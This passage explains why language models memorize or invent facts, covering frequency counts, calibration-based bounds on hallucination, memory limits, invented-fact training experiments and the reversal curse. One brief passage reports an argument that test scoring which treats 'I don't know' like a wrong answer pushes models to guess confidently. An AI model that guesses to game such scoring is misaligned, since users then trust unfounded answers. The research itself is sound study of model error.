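Searching the training data for one name misses statements of the same fact that use another name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on the name by asking about the same facts with different names for the subject. Pythia-12B correctly said that David Guetta is a DJ, but it said that Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, is an actor. It gave the right sport for Pepillo II but the wrong one when the same person was called José García Castro. In 23.7% of cases in a pilot with PopQA questions, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly.

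Models still seem to combine some of what they read under different names. Nishida and colleagues found that when questions used the subject's usual name, the total number of mentions under all names helped predict accuracy. Once they controlled for that total, the count for the usual name added almost nothing. These correlations were weak (between 0.10 and 0.20), so most of the variation in accuracy had other causes.

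Counting a fact in only one language can also make it look rarer than it was in the model's training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through its training and found that fact frequency was the main influence on recall in every language. But the model could also recall some facts that were rare in a non-English language, mostly because it had learned them from English text. Kandpal and colleagues searched only the English part of BLOOM's multilingual training data, so their counts for BLOOM have this limitation.

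*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model may also be able to work out an answer, or make an educated guess, from text that states only related facts. The paper therefore measures how accuracy changes with the number of times a fact has appeared in training, rather than trying to find the moment the model learned it.

When a count misses a fact's other names, its appearances in other languages, or related facts, the model seems to answer questions about facts that rarely appeared in training. This raises accuracy among facts with low counts and flattens the slope of accuracy against frequency. A steep slope is therefore usually better evidence that a kind of fact is arbitrary than a flat slope is evidence that it is derivable.

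### From a slope to a single answer

A slope describes a group of questions, but it can give a probability for a single answer. Suppose that a model gets 20% of questions of some kind right when the subject never appeared in training, 25% when the fact is rare and 60% when it is frequent. If the guess rate is 20% throughout, the formula gives the share of facts that the model recalled as (accuracy − 0.2) / 0.8:

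| Fact frequency | Right (%) | Recalled (%) | Share of right answers that the model recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 25 | 6 | 25 |
| Frequent | 60 | 50 | 83 |

When a model answers correctly, it probably recalled the fact if it appears often in training and guessed if it appears rarely. The plot can't show which correct answers are exceptions.

The share of right answers that come from recall depends heavily on the guess rate, as it did for Halvorsen's birthday and nationality. Even if a model gets only 5% of rarely mentioned birthdays right, about 95% of those right answers come from recall. For nationalities, we usually can't tell whether the model recalled or guessed an individual answer, even with a perfectly measured slope.

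Frequency doesn't fully determine whether a model learns and retains a particular fact. During training, Gottesman and colleagues' largest model learned some facts that had appeared no more than ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than 1,000 times. A right answer about a rare fact may therefore be recall, and a wrong answer about a famous one doesn't show that the fact was missing from the training text. To find out whether a model could tell that a particular person is Norwegian without having read it, a researcher would have to test that fact directly, for instance by training a second model without the texts that state it.

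## Why arbitrary facts lead models to make things up

The rarity of a fact in the training text explains why a model can't recall an obscure person's birthday, but not why it gives a wrong date instead of saying "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, even though it was asked to answer only if it knew. Researchers have traced such answers to the many facts missing from the training text and to the model's limited memory for the facts that are there.

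### Calibration

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration doesn't require much skill. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

Kalai and Vempala adapted the idea to language models, which assign a probability to everything they could write. They group together all the statements to which a model gives about the same probability, and call the model calibrated if each group's total probability matches the group's share of the kind of text that the model learned from. Different wordings of the same birthday count as one statement, because the definition concerns information rather than wording.

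*Pretraining*, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration. If a model gives a group of statements too little total probability, it could predict the text better by raising it, so further training should reduce the mismatch. In 2023, OpenAI found that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, which fits this reasoning.

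### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, a random sample of all those that people publish. Of these, 200 are *singletons*, facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone new is the share of singletons, 200/1,000 or 20%. I. J. Good published this method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

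To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 1,000 statements at random. There is a 20% chance that it is a singleton, meaning that none of the other 999 mentions the same person's birthday. A 1,001st statement is in almost the same position relative to the first 1,000, so its chance of being about someone new is also about 20%.

The 200 singletons help estimate how many birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The singletons are not themselves the facts that the model gets wrong. They were in the training text, and the model may have stored them all.

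Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why singletons may not disappear even when the training text covers most of the web. Developers work hard to remove duplicate pages, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton. And in many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala used the estimate to show that a calibrated model must make up arbitrary facts. Applied to the birthdays, their argument has three steps:

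1. About 20% of new birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the training text left out.
2. The model can't tell which of the unseen statements are true. To match the real text, it must still give them about 20% of its probability in total.
3. Each of these people has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

A calibrated model that writes statements about birthdays will therefore be wrong about 20% of the time, even if all its training data was true. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability, like the forecaster who repeats the annual average, could also be calibrated, but it would be wrong far more often.

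The general result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here F is the number of true facts, H is the number of similar false statements, and n is the number of training examples. For lunches like Alexa Wilkins's tuna sandwich, false statements outnumber true ones by so much that the third term is close to zero. If half of all posts about such lunches are singletons, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

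For birthdays, however, the third term is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points. Subtracting that from 20% gives a negative number, so the formula guarantees nothing. The three steps still make sense, but a useful guarantee for birthdays requires a sharper theorem.

### Judging whether an answer is valid

Kalai and colleagues proved one in 2025 by comparing two tasks: generating an answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. They imagined a test in which half of the answers are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge if it accepts each answer to which it gives a probability above some threshold. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364, one divided by the number of wrong dates. They showed that:

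error rate ≥ 2 × share misjudged − V/W − miscalibration

The error rate is how often the model generates a wrong answer. V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and W is the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so V is 2 and W is 364.

A model might know the answers to 80% of birthday questions and, for the other 20%, spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold, so as a judge the model rejects every date for these people, including the right one. It misjudges 20% of the valid answers, which make up half of the test, so its error rate on the whole test is 10%. Doubling that gives 20%, and subtracting 2/364 leaves a minimum error rate of 19.5% when the model answers the questions itself. Its real error rate is 19.9%, because its guesses for the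 people whose birthdays it doesn't know are right once in 365 attempts.

The theorem holds because each kind of misjudgement leads to errors in generation. If the model accepts a wrong answer, it gives that answer a fairly high probability and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects right answers, calibration requires it to give all the answers it rejects as much probability in total as they have in real text. The few right answers in this group can take up only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to wrong ones.

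Kalai and colleagues then applied this result to their model of arbitrary facts, in which the right answer to each question is random and independent of all the others. The training text may contain abstentions, and some questions can come up much more often than others, just as celebrities' birthdays do. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

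N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate is the share of those examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text, ignoring abstentions. With 1,000 statements and 200 singletons, the term containing N is about 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. With 100 million statements and 20 million singletons, that term falls to 1.5 percentage points, and a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

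Kalai and colleagues also proved, in the same theorem, that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, at most 20.1% in the larger example. For large amounts of text, the singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on arbitrary facts.

The version that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026 has the same formula. It adds that the formula gives no minimum error rate when there are no singletons, as with the capitals of most countries. Both versions assume that people ask about subjects in the same proportions as those subjects appear in the training text. Users who ask about obscure people more often than that should expect more errors.

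### How abstention and later training avoid the bound

A model that outputs "I don't know" whenever it lacks an answer makes no errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could avoid hallucination entirely by building a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that match their training text.

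The birthday example shows how abstention avoids the bound. Suppose the model now says "I don't know" to the 20% of questions it can't answer. The training text would have given dates for those people, so the model no longer matches it, and its miscalibration rises to 20 percentage points. Subtracting this from the earlier 19.5% brings the lower bound on the error rate below zero.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem by itself. A calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as the text does. But where such text would give dates that weren't in its training data, the model would still have to give dates at the same rate, and most of them would be wrong.

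Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, partly to make it more truthful. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after this training than before it. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, since further training can reduce hallucination while making calibration worse. The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI tested calibration on multiple-choice questions and the theory is about statements that a model generates. Still, the singleton rate does not set a minimum hallucination rate for the finished models that people use.

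Later training can also make models guess more. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer on tests encourages developers to produce models that guess. A model can then lose its calibration without learning to abstain.

Das and Srivastava (2026) ask in *Innovation* whether a model could avoid hallucination just by being badly calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and true ones are rare, a model with an innovation rate above zero will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

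They reason that if such a model spreads the probability it gives to unseen statements widely, most of it falls on false statements because there are so many. If it concentrates the probability on a few statements, those are probably false too, because the model had no way to pick the true ones. For birthdays, a model that gives 30% of its probability to unseen statements will on average give 29.9% to false ones. More training text helps only if it reduces that 30%.

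This result shows that abstaining is the kind of miscalibration that prevents hallucination, because a model that abstains stops making claims beyond its training text. Replacing an even spread of probability across dates with a confident guess doesn't help. The result doesn't apply to derivable facts, because unseen statements about them are not equally likely to be true. For example, a model can correctly give the currency used at a café it has never read about, which goes beyond its training text but isn't a hallucination.

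Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But they counted a text as a hallucination if a human or another language model didn't accept it as a review. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether the models wrote sensible text, and it provides little evidence about whether they state facts correctly.

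### Changing the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared. They drew samples of 10,000 real film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of singletons between samples and trained a simple model on each sample. The model generated each entry based only on the previous one, so it could begin with one film and continue with details from another.

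As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements that the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%, half the increase expected from the singleton share alone. This is compatible with the bound because the theory subtracts miscalibration from the singleton share, and miscalibration also rose.

Miao and Kearns then further trained four small language models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies with details such as a birth date, a home town and an employer. The share of biographies that were singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across the training sets, and the models again hallucinated less when that share was lower.

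The theory also implies that some kinds of miscalibration should reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this by training the smallest T5 model extra times on 5% of its examples towards the end of training. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed roughly the same. They suggest that the model became overconfident about the repeated examples and so generated uncertain claims less often.

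Early repetition reduced hallucination in the two GPT-2 models by 8% to 10%, but late repetition increased it. The theory doesn't explain this effect of timing. The method may also lead a model to mention the repeated facts too often.

These experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination, but they don't isolate its cause. The training sets were all the same size, so those with more repetition contained fewer different facts. Models trained on the more repetitive sets may have hallucinated less because fewer facts were missing from their training data, or because they had fewer facts to store.

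### Facts that are only partly arbitrary

The bounds assume that a model has no clue about a fact it hasn't met, but for many real facts it has some. Suppose again that the training text left out the answers to 20% of the questions and that the model recalls all the others. How often it is wrong then depends on how well it can guess:

| Fact | Chance of guessing right | Wrong answers overall (%) |
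|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 1 in 365 | 19.9 |
| Native language of someone with a telling name | 82% | 3.6 |
| Last digit of an ISBN, given the other twelve | 100% | 0 |

Suppose a name suggests one language with 90% probability and another with 10%. A calibrated model gives the first language 90% of the time and the second 10%, so it is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If it always gave the more likely language, it would be right 90% of the time but no longer calibrated. The singleton rate therefore greatly overstates how often models get largely derivable facts wrong.

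Uzunoglu and colleagues used this idea to explain how a model can make scientific discoveries. A discovery is a true statement that isn't in the training data, so it must come from the same unseen region as hallucinations. They expect discoveries to come from the "frontier", their middle group of plausible but unsettled candidates. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model will make one false proposal per discovery on average, compared with nine false proposals per discovery if the chance is 10%.

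Under some further assumptions, the singleton rate provably also limits how much probability a calibrated model can give to discoveries. If its training data had few singletons, such a model would rarely propose anything new, true or false.

To test this, they trained models from two families on data with different shares of singletons. The tasks were to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. A larger share of singletons consistently led to more discoveries, and the diversity of the training data didn't explain the effect. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated, as the theory predicts.

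If evaluators discouraged every claim beyond the training data, they would prevent invented birthdays, but also good inferences about facts that a model could have derived.

### Errors about facts that the model has met

Missing facts can't explain everything that models make up. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, such as reading lists, CVs and publishers' pages, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited memory may be one reason.

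A model could divide the calendar into 20 groups of about 18 dates and store only which group each person's birthday belongs to. This takes 4.3 bits per person instead of 8.5 for the full date. The model can then check only whether a proposed date is in the right group, so it will accept every true birthday but also about 17 wrong dates for each person. If someone asks for a birthday, the model can narrow the answer down to about 18 dates but will usually pick a wrong one.

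Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved that something like this is the best use of limited memory. Their theory assumes that the model has seen every true fact during training, that any other statement counts as false, and that the model is free to reject any statement. The facts are random, so no pattern helps identify them, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true, and logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

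When a model has too little memory to classify every statement correctly, its best strategy is to give every fact the same high score. Most false statements get a score of zero, but some get the same high score as the facts, so abstaining on low scores doesn't remove them. Forgetting some facts completely would be worse, because the penalty for confidently rejecting a true statement is large.

Xu and colleagues, in their work on rules and facts, derived a formula for how many false statements a model must accept. It measures information in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms, so that one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the model's scores carry at most R nats per fact about which statements are true, and it accepts every true fact, then:

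share of false statements accepted ≥ e^(−R)

With 3 nats per fact, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. For a birthday, that would be about 18 of the 364 wrong dates, close to the result of dividing the calendar into 20 groups. The formula is exact only as the share of true statements among all candidates approaches zero, so it is approximate for birthdays, where one date in 365 is right.

A model can accept fewer false statements if it also rejects some true ones. Xu and colleagues give a more general formula, in which a is the share of true facts that the model accepts:

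share of false statements accepted ≥ e^(−(R + h(a))/a)

The function h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) measures the uncertainty about whether the model will accept a given fact. With R = 3, the formula gives these minimums:

| True facts accepted (%) | False statements accepted, at least (%) | Wrong birthdays out of 364 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

Refusing more often therefore helps, but the model also refuses questions it could have answered correctly. For a model that accepts every fact, storing one more nat per fact cuts the minimum from 5% to 1.8%.

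Guo and Li tested their theory by training small models, with between about 9,000 and 33,000 parameters, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models scored some new strings as highly as the real ones. When the researchers increased the training penalty for missing a real string, the models recognized more real strings but also accepted many more false ones.

They found the same pattern after further training Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 random identifiers or 10,000 real ISBNs. In these 12 runs, the information in the model's scores was only 14% to 22% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates. The theory therefore describes these models well, but they were learning to judge whether a string was real, which is a different task from answering questions in ordinary conversation.

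Guo and Li argue that even when a model has billions of parameters and plenty of room for birthdays, what matters is how much memory training devotes to them. Developers use training methods that discourage pure memorization, and facts compete for space with language and reasoning, which matter more for predicting text. When Guo and Li trained Qwen3.5-2B on identifiers and ISBNs, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. These stored less than 0.3 bits each, compared with about 2 bits per parameter in the models trained from scratch. This shows that a model may use far less than its full capacity, but it doesn't measure how much memory a large commercial model devotes to birthdays.

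Abstention works less well for facts a model has partly stored than for facts it lacks. A model can learn to abstain when its training data never mentioned a person, but if it has stored part of someone's birthday, it may be as confident in a wrong date as in the right one. Looking the fact up avoids the problem because the model no longer has to store it.

### Why models get derivable facts wrong

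A rule can cover any number of cases, so a model need not store each one separately. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to get systematic facts wrong, even ones absent from its training data. When a model gets one wrong, the cause is usually how it represents or applies the rule.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both sentences the two words before the pronoun are "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her" and "his". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

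More training text can't fix this, but a model that takes in the whole sentence can solve the problem easily. Even a better model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that its training text left out, but one more sentence stating the date could be enough.

The number of singletons is therefore a poor guide to errors on derivable facts. An evaluator should instead look at what makes the rule hard to apply. With an ISBN's check digit, a model might make a mistake in the multiplication or addition. DeepSeek-V3 had trouble counting letters in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it received the word in chunks. Kalai and colleagues also mention problems that no realistic computer could solve, such as decrypting a message without the key, and questions that differ greatly from those in the training text. Their example of such a question is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is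 heavier. This question may be rare in training text, and some models may get it wrong.

Some errors, such as giving the wrong weekday for someone's birth, could come from either a wrong fact or a wrong calculation. Asking separately for the birth date and for the weekday of a given date can show which the model got wrong.

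## Experiments with invented facts and invented rules

Measurements on real facts always leave some doubt about what a model was trained on. Counts of training documents include pages that never state the fact, and a model may have learned the fact from a page that no search would find. An *invented fact* removes this doubt. Because researchers make it up for the experiment, they know exactly how often it appears in training and in what words, and they can leave it out altogether. They also decide how to assign the answers. If they pair made-up names with random birthdays, the names give no clue to the birthdays and the guess rate is exactly 1 in 365. If they also invent a rule, they know which facts follow from it.

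### Filling a model with invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people to measure how much a model can store. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park. A program picked every detail at random except the working city:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
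| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Working city | Fixed by the employer | 0 |

These add up to 47.6 bits per person. The working city is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so it is the one derivable fact in each biography. A model that has learned where the 263 companies are headquartered can infer it for everyone, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li left it out of their count. An ordinary accuracy score would weight it the same as a birth date.

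To estimate how much a model had stored, the researchers took the bits in the facts and subtracted the surprisal that remained after training. For example, a model that gives the right birth date a probability of 50% has 1 bit of surprisal left, so it has stored about 15 of the 16 bits. They ignored words such as "was born on", since predicting those requires no knowledge of the person. Names also take up memory, and picking 10 million of them from 160 million possible ones adds about 4 bits per person. With names included, 10 million biographies contain about 516 million bits.

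When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, across sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters. The models learned nearly all the facts if these came to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so the 10 million biographies would need about 290 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models held about 1 bit per parameter. Li combines the 2-bit estimate with the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured on random strings to get a rough range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

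After some further training on questions and answers, these models could answer questions about the people in the biographies, but this depended on varying the wording of the biographies. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that if each person's biography always used the same sentences, a model could memorize the text and still answer almost no questions about it.

The other text in the training data also affects how much knowledge a model stores. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text was "junk" that contained no useful knowledge. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. When each appeared 1,000 times, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, although nobody told the models what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu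 and Li compare the marker to adding a website's name, such as wikipedia.org, to each of its pages.

### How facts enter a model, and hallucinations with them

Zucchet and colleagues used similar biographies to follow a model through training. They removed the link between employer and city, so no fact followed from any other. Their main model had 44 million parameters and learned about 64,000 people in three stages:

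1. It quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as how often each university appears. At this point it predicted as well as possible for a model that knows nothing about individuals.
2. Its predictions stayed at that level for a while. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. It began to connect people with their own details, and its accuracy rose from near zero.

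The plateau seems to be the time the model needs to develop a way of recalling facts. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model but replaced its attention weights with those of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. During the plateau, the original model increasingly used the person's name, rather than the surrounding words, to predict a detail.

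Even the recall of arbitrary facts therefore relies on something general, because the model uses the same procedure for everyone. It can learn this procedure on a small group first. With 128,000 people, a model trained first on a subset and then on everyone got 94.9% of the details right. Another model, trained only on 83,000 people, got 97.7% of their details right, but that would be only about 63% of the details of all 128,000.

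Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people held out of training. During the plateau, it spread its probability over the possible answers in about the right proportions, which is the best possible prediction for people absent from the training text. Soon after it began to learn about the people in its training text, it started to give confident wrong answers about the held-out people. On average it was still less confident about them than about the people in its training text, so a confidence threshold would catch some of these errors but not all.

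This goes beyond what Kalai and Vempala's theorem requires. A calibrated model that has to name a stranger's birthday will also be wrong, but it gives each date only a small probability, so its uncertainty is easy to detect. Zucchet and colleagues' model lost that calibration as it gained knowledge. If the facts had been derivable, the model could have reached the right answers by applying what it had learned about other people.

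Adding new people after training was harder. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model on new biographies, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. More training on people who had appeared only rarely in a model's training data didn't cause this drop, and raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%.

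### Accuracy on facts that the model has never met

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts but controlled what their models had seen by training small models from scratch on those facts alone. The facts came mainly from a table of 10 million Chinese companies, which included details such as each company's registration number, legal representative, longitude and type.

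Lu and colleagues trained a model with 500 million parameters that memorized all 4.3 million facts in its training data. It then gave exactly the right answer for 30.4% of the facts about companies that were not in that data. This figure directly measures the guess rate, which researchers can usually only estimate for real facts. It rose to 32.6% when they started from a model that already had ordinary language training.

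The average covers very different kinds of detail. The model could easily predict a company's type from its name. It sometimes got the longitude exactly right when the name contained a place such as Zhangjiajie, because it had been trained on other companies there. It could often predict the rough size of a company's registered capital, such as between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan for a fruit shop and between 10 million and 1 billion for an investment company. In general, the details that models memorized most easily were also the ones they predicted best for new companies. A strong link between name and answer explains both, because the model can infer more of the answer from the name and has less to memorize.

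One might expect models to save memory by inferring derivable facts instead of storing them. Lu and colleagues tested this by having a model learn two related sets of facts together, and comparing the result with two unrelated sets of the same size:

- A company's type and its type code were easier to learn together than separately.
- Learning which number belongs to a company didn't make it easier to learn which company has that number.
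- Learning the longitudes of companies didn't make it easier to learn the differences between them.

The last result is the most striking, because anyone who has both longitudes can subtract one from the other, yet the models seem to have stored the differences as if they were arbitrary. However, these models had at most 41 million parameters, had no other training in arithmetic, and had to answer immediately, without writing out the subtraction. The result shows that a model can treat a derivable fact as an arbitrary one, but it doesn't show that a model that can subtract would do so.

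Lu and colleagues also found severe forgetting. A small model that learned only book authors recalled 76.1% of them. When the model had learned longitudes first, it recalled only 13.1% of the authors and none of the longitudes.

### Learning that A is B but not that B is A

The registration numbers are an example of a more general failure. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", even though the second follows from the first. For example, if Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington.

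*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment with invented celebrities. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so that neither gave a clue to the other. Each description fitted only one person. In the training sentences, the name always came first for some celebrities and the description always came first for others. When the researchers gave a model the second half of a sentence after training and asked for the first, it was no more likely to produce the right answer than to produce random words.

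This is less surprising given how models learn. When a training sentence puts Barrington's name before the title, the model learns to predict the title from the name. It never has to predict the name from the title, so training on that sentence doesn't directly make her name more probable after the title.

Other training methods do better on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps using the words on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got 0%. A new way of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This gave far better results on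 reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same total computation.

These methods seem to teach the model each fact in both directions rather than how to reverse a fact. If so, they may use more of the model's capacity, since Lu and colleagues' small models used as much capacity for the two directions of one fact as for two unrelated facts.

The experiments are from 2023 and 2024, and the 0% for Llama doesn't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do. Questions about famous people can't settle this, because training text usually states well-known facts in both directions, so a model can answer both questions without being able to reverse anything. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even trillions of words of training text don't solve the problem, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one direction. Testing whether a current model can reverse facts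 therefore requires invented ones.

The reversal curse also complicates the definition of a derivable fact. The name of the film's director follows from a sentence in the training text, so it has no entropy for a reasoner that can search everything it has read. But for a model that can recall the sentence only from its beginning, the name is as hard to produce as an arbitrary fact.

### Rules and random labels in one training set

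The experiments so far mostly test either storage or inference. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, combined the two in a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each training example is a list of random numbers, x, with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden list of weights, w, provides the rule:

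- With probability 1 − ε, the label is the sign of w · x, the weighted sum of the numbers.
- With probability ε, the label is the result of a coin toss.

The labels decided by coin toss are the arbitrary facts. The learner sees the numbers and the labels but doesn't know which labels follow the rule. A child learning English is in a similar position when hearing "jumped" and "went" without being told which is irregular.

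Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The *generalization error* is the share of new examples that the learner labels differently from the rule. The *memorization error* is the share of randomly labelled training examples for which the learner does not return the training label. A learner that has learned the rule perfectly but memorized none of the random labels has a generalization error of 0% and a memorization error of 50%, because half of the random labels match the rule by chance.

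Most research on learning treats random labels as noise that a good model should ignore. Models are often trained to ignore it with *regularization*, a penalty on large parameters that makes individual examples harder to fit. The learners in this study had their lowest memorization error with almost no regularization. Many of them had their lowest generalization error with more regularization, but they then got some of the facts wrong.

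The simplest learner, which can only compute weighted sums, never did well on both. The researchers then analysed kernel methods, which behave like extremely wide neural networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. For one standard type, they found the exact amount of regularization that is best for learning the rule:

best regularization = c × μ₁² − μ⋆², or almost zero if this is negative

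Here μ₁ measures how strongly the method responds to simple weighted sums, which help it learn the rule. The other number, μ⋆, measures how strongly it responds to more complicated patterns, which help it store individual examples. The constant c = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 depends only on the share of random labels:

| Random labels (%) | c |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 5.28 |

With 10% random labels, a method with μ₁² = 1 and μ⋆² = 0.94 learns the rule as well as any method of this type and also recalls every fact. If μ⋆² is 0.5, the method needs a regularization of 0.44 to learn the rule equally well, and it then forgets some facts. If μ⋆² is larger than 0.94, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. The more random labels there are, the larger μ⋆ has to be to do both.

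A test of the rule alone would therefore give the same score to methods that retain all the facts and methods that lose many of them. Someone who used that test to choose the regularization could harm recall without noticing.

The trade-off isn't inevitable. Farné and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,144 photographs. The labels of cats and dogs followed a rule (+1 for cats and −1 for dogs), while 1,228 photographs of cars had random labels. They trained networks on all the photographs, then froze everything but the last layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. A four-layer network reproduced the label of every car even at the setting that best separated new cats from new dogs. A two-layer network whose earlier layers had random parameters got a substantial share of the car labels wrong at its best setting. Training those earlier layers reduced these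 errors but didn't eliminate them. The researchers don't know how training produces this improvement, or whether the additional layers are responsible for it.

### More rules in the same amount of memory

In Farné and colleagues' model there is only one rule, and the facts don't interact with it. Xu and colleagues studied facts that combine under many rules. In their analysis, the three kinds of information that a model retains add up:

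information retained = rules + arbitrary facts, given the rules + record of which examples it saw

Suppose a model has stored that Alice's father is Bob, that Bob's mother is Carol and that a father's mother is a grandmother. It needs no more information to work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother.

All three parts have to fit into the same memory. Xu and colleagues use this to extend their formula for the false statements that a model must accept if it accepts every true fact. If the model can retain at most C nats, and the rules and the record need at least C₁ and C₂ of them, then for n arbitrary facts:

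share of false statements accepted ≥ e^(−(C − C₁ − C₂)/n)

With 30,000 nats and 10,000 facts, the effect looks like this:

| Nats for rules and record | Nats left per fact | False statements accepted, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 36.8 |

Rules can also save memory, because one rule about grandmothers replaces a separate entry for every grandmother. Whether learning a rule leaves more or less room for arbitrary facts depends on how many derived facts the model would otherwise have to store.

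Xu and colleagues tested the competition for memory with artificial family relations, using meaningless symbols for the people and the relations. They trained models with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on 24,704 arbitrary facts and a similar number of derived ones. They used 16, 256 or 6,400 rules and kept the number of facts the same.

To count errors, they found the lowest probability that a model gave to any true statement, then counted the false versions of the arbitrary facts that had at least that probability. Any cutoff low enough to accept every true statement would also accept those false ones. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally made more of these errors than models of the same size with 16 or 256 rules. Larger models made fewer errors, and the largest could avoid them entirely, but the model size needed to avoid them increased with the number of rules.

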